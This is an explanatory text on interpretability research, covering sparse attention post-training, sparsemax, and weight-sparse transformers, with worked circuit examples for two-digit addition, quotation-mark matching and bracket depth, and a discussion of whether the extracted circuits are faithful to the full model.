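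## Two-digit sums and bracket depth: training models to have readable attention

Mihaila left BERT unchanged and trained a second network to explain it. Other researchers train the model itself differently, hoping to make its attention maps show the algorithm. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) first tried this on two-digit addition in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.

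The two transformers trained on two-digit sums each had four layers, one head per layer and a vocabulary of 13 tokens: the ten digits, "+", "=" and "?". One was trained normally. The other, the sparse model, was trained with a penalty on attention connections, which are pairs of positions between which a head passes information. Both models predicted the sums correctly, but the ordinary one spread its attention over so many positions that its attention maps showed no recognizable method. In the sparse model's first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the digits that have to be added. In the second layer, it attended to the carry only when there was one.

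### One sum with a carry

For 47 + 25 = 72, the sparse model's maps suggest these steps:

1. In the first layer, the position of the answer's last digit attends to the 7 and the 5, and the position of its first digit attends to the 4 and the 2.
2. The feed-forward layer works out that the units add up to 12, which gives a 2 and a carry, and that the tens add up to 6.
3. In the second layer, the tens position attends to the carry, and the 6 becomes a 7.

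For 42 + 25, the units add up to only 7, so the connection in step 3 is absent. The maps show the attention in steps 1 and 3, while step 2 is an inference about what must happen between them.

This reading can be tested. Replacing the 5 in 47 + 25 with a 2 should remove the second-layer connection and change the answer to 69. Blocking the connection in the original sum should produce 62. A sum such as 57 + 48 = 105 would be a harder test, because its tens add up to 9 and the hundreds digit depends on the carry from the units. Draye and colleagues report no interventions on these models, and they trained only one model of each kind. The maps are therefore good evidence of where the sparse model got its information, but weaker evidence that the model follows the school method for every sum.

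### How training closes connections

The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a penalty on ordinary attention weights would leave many small ones. Small weights can still matter, as in the classifier that Pruthi and colleagues trained to hide its use of pronouns. Draye and colleagues therefore give every connection a gate that is either open or closed:

$$G_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij} A_{ij} v_j$$

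The function $\sigma$ turns the match between query and key into the probability that the gate $G_{ij}$ is open (1) rather than closed (0). A closed gate blocks the value vector. Gradients can't pass through the random choice between open and closed, so training uses a smooth approximation. The sum of all the probabilities is $N$, the expected number of open gates.

The addition model had a fixed penalty on $N$. For language models that have already been trained, the method starts from the existing weights and looks for the smallest $N$ that keeps the prediction error $L$ at or below a target $\tau$:

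$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \big[\, N + \lambda\,(L - \tau) \,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. When the error is above the target, $\lambda$ grows and training focuses on improving predictions. When the error is below the target, $\lambda$ shrinks and training closes more gates.

A token behind a closed gate can still affect the output, because its score stays in the softmax sum. In the "the cats" example, if the gate on "the" were closed, the sparse map would show only the connection to "cats", but "the" would still reduce the output to a tenth. Whether a gate is open or closed can also convey information. In the addition model, the presence of the second-layer connection could be enough to signal a carry.

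### The results on language models

Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo 7B.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Prediction error before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target for the error afterwards | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. If the errors were computed with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo. This is a small drop, though not quite the unchanged performance that the abstract claims. OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

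In the sparse GPT-2, a head used fewer than ten connections on a text of 64 tokens, so it contributed nothing at most positions. Attention sinks also almost disappeared. The model attended to the first token mainly in its first three layers and hardly at all in the last seven. This fits the softmax explanation of sinks, since closed gates can keep a head idle without a sink.

To compare circuits (the sets of components responsible for a task), the researchers ranked heads by activation patching and counted how many they needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the count fell from 61 heads to 9. The remaining heads had attention maps like those of textbook induction heads, with each letter attending a fixed distance back. But the string repeats at only one distance, so, as with ABCDEFABC, the maps don't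 show how a head finds the letter.

On other tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right person's name, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in connections is less impressive because a model that has lost over 99% of its connections has few left for any circuit to use. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows the same problem in a vision transformer with most of its weights set to zero. At 70% and 90% sparsity, its circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but they were no smaller as a share of the remaining weights.

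The number of heads is more informative, because the sparse models still had all their heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. If attention superposition is one reason single heads are hard to interpret, having fewer heads share a task should help.

### The objection from earlier sparse models

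A short list of positions is not necessarily a short list of words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested this on three text classification tasks with LSTMs and transformers. They replaced the softmax with sparsemax, which chooses the weights $p$ closest to the scores $z$:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z) = \arg\min_{p} \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the softmax gives about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

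Sparsemax acted on the attention over the encoder's output vectors, which already mixed information from many words. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the words influenced each vector, from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has equal influence). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93, with or without sparse attention. A word could therefore still have influence when the vector at its position had a weight of zero.

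On film reviews, they also used an adjustable version of sparsemax. As attention became sparser, it agreed less with the two measures of word importance that Jain and Wallace had used. They suggest that sparse attention may make the encoder spread information over more positions. Their measurements don't clearly support this, since the spread was slightly lower with sparsemax in five of six comparisons. Like Jain and Wallace, they don't treat the importance measures as ground truth, and they cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did improve explanations.

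The addition model avoids much of this problem because its attention is sparse in every layer. In the first layer, each digit's vector still represents only that digit and perhaps its position. A reader can therefore trace the carry in 47 + 25 from the tens position to the position that computed it, and from there to the 7 and the 5. In the models of Meister and colleagues, a reader could trace back only as far as the encoder's output.

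The sparse GPT-2 is harder to trace. Fewer than ten connections per head still add up to roughly 10 to 20 per position across all 144 heads, so a late vector may combine information from much of a 64-token text. Draye and colleagues measured circuit size rather than how widely influence spreads over the input words, so their results don't answer the objection for language models. They also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

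### Sparse weights and the closing quotation mark

Sparse attention doesn't simplify the values or the feed-forward layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead made the learned matrices sparse. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

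The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 tasks with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was frozen at its average value. The parts of these circuits were much smaller than attention heads, for example a single neuron or a single entry of a query, key or value vector. At equal prediction error on code, the sparse models' circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits of dense models, whose weights are almost all nonzero.

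One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query is nearly constant, so the last position attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

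This head's attention map correctly shows where the answer comes from, but it would look the same for both kinds of quotation mark, because the type is encoded in the value. Gao and colleagues could read the rest of the mechanism from the weights, since the whole circuit had only nine connections.

### Tracking bracket depth by averaging

In another task, the model had to close a flat list with "]" and a nested one with "]]". The circuit begins with a head whose attention is almost uniform, like the first layer of the hand-built bracket models. One entry of its value vectors is active at every opening bracket, so the head outputs the share of opening brackets among the tokens so far.

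A second head turns this share into a yes-or-no decision. It has a built-in sink, a learned constant $b$ in the softmax that belongs to no token:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. The weights on the tokens can now add up to less than 1. The share of opening brackets sets the query, and the head produces a substantial output only if the scores exceed the sink. Suppose that every token's score is 100 times the share and that $b$ is 17:

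| List so far | Tokens | Opening brackets | Share | Total weight on tokens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1% | "]" |
| Nested | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 99.5% | "]]" |
| Nested, with a longer inner list | 20 | 2 | 0.1 | 2% | "]", which is wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted the error in the last row from the circuit, then found it in the complete model. They also made the model close a flat list with "]]" by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. These results are strong evidence for the averaging, because the circuit let them predict mistakes on new kinds of input. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use an average too.

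Sparse weights therefore made the algorithm readable without making all the attention maps readable, since the first head's map is still nearly uniform.

### What the circuits cost and what they leave out

Gao and colleagues found that the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for their tasks. The model still performed well when they froze everything outside a task's circuit, but performed far worse when they froze only the circuit.

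Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the predictions worse. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. Their description of the bracket circuit omits 11 attention entries and 48 neurons that they considered redundant or unimportant to the explanation.

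A circuit can also perform a task while misrepresenting the model's attention. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and repeated the search for circuits. In one task, the model had to continue "when rita went to the park," with "she". One head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The extracted circuit contained none of this head's queries or keys, so in the circuit the head attended uniformly to all positions it could see. The circuit still predicted the right pronoun because the value entries it kept were active almost only at names.

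Here, the full model's ordinary attention map was a better guide than the circuit. Gao and colleagues' two tests might not reveal the mistake, because the circuit is sufficient and removing its value entries could also damage the full model if that model uses them.

The search even found a circuit for a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. This circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 parts, while the real pronoun task needed about 10. Drori set the removed parts to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. He regards his results as evidence against the search method, not against sparse training.

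Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight at a time to zero and checked whether a short description could predict where that weight mattered in new text. The descriptions were reliable for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. The study examined only feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show that attention became easier to understand.

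### Whether a sparse model explains the dense one

The ordinary and sparse addition models were trained separately, so the sparse model's readable attention maps are not evidence of how the ordinary model handles a carry. The sparse and dense language models are more closely related, because post-training starts from the dense model's weights. Even so, the most important heads in the sparse and dense versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only about 40% to 50% on two tasks. For individual attention connections, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues say that they did not aim to preserve the dense model's circuit, and that training reorganized the computation.

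Gao and colleagues tried to keep the two models aligned. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its internal vectors into those of an existing dense model and back. They then switched the sparse model's entry for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated this change for the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

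These interventions show that the dense model responds to a direction found with the help of the sparse one, but not that both models use the same heads or have similar attention maps. The match matters less for an application that can use the sparse model itself. That may be practical with sparse attention, since OLMo lost little accuracy, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as a drawback. Replacing a large language model with one that has sparse weights is unrealistic for now because of the computation required.
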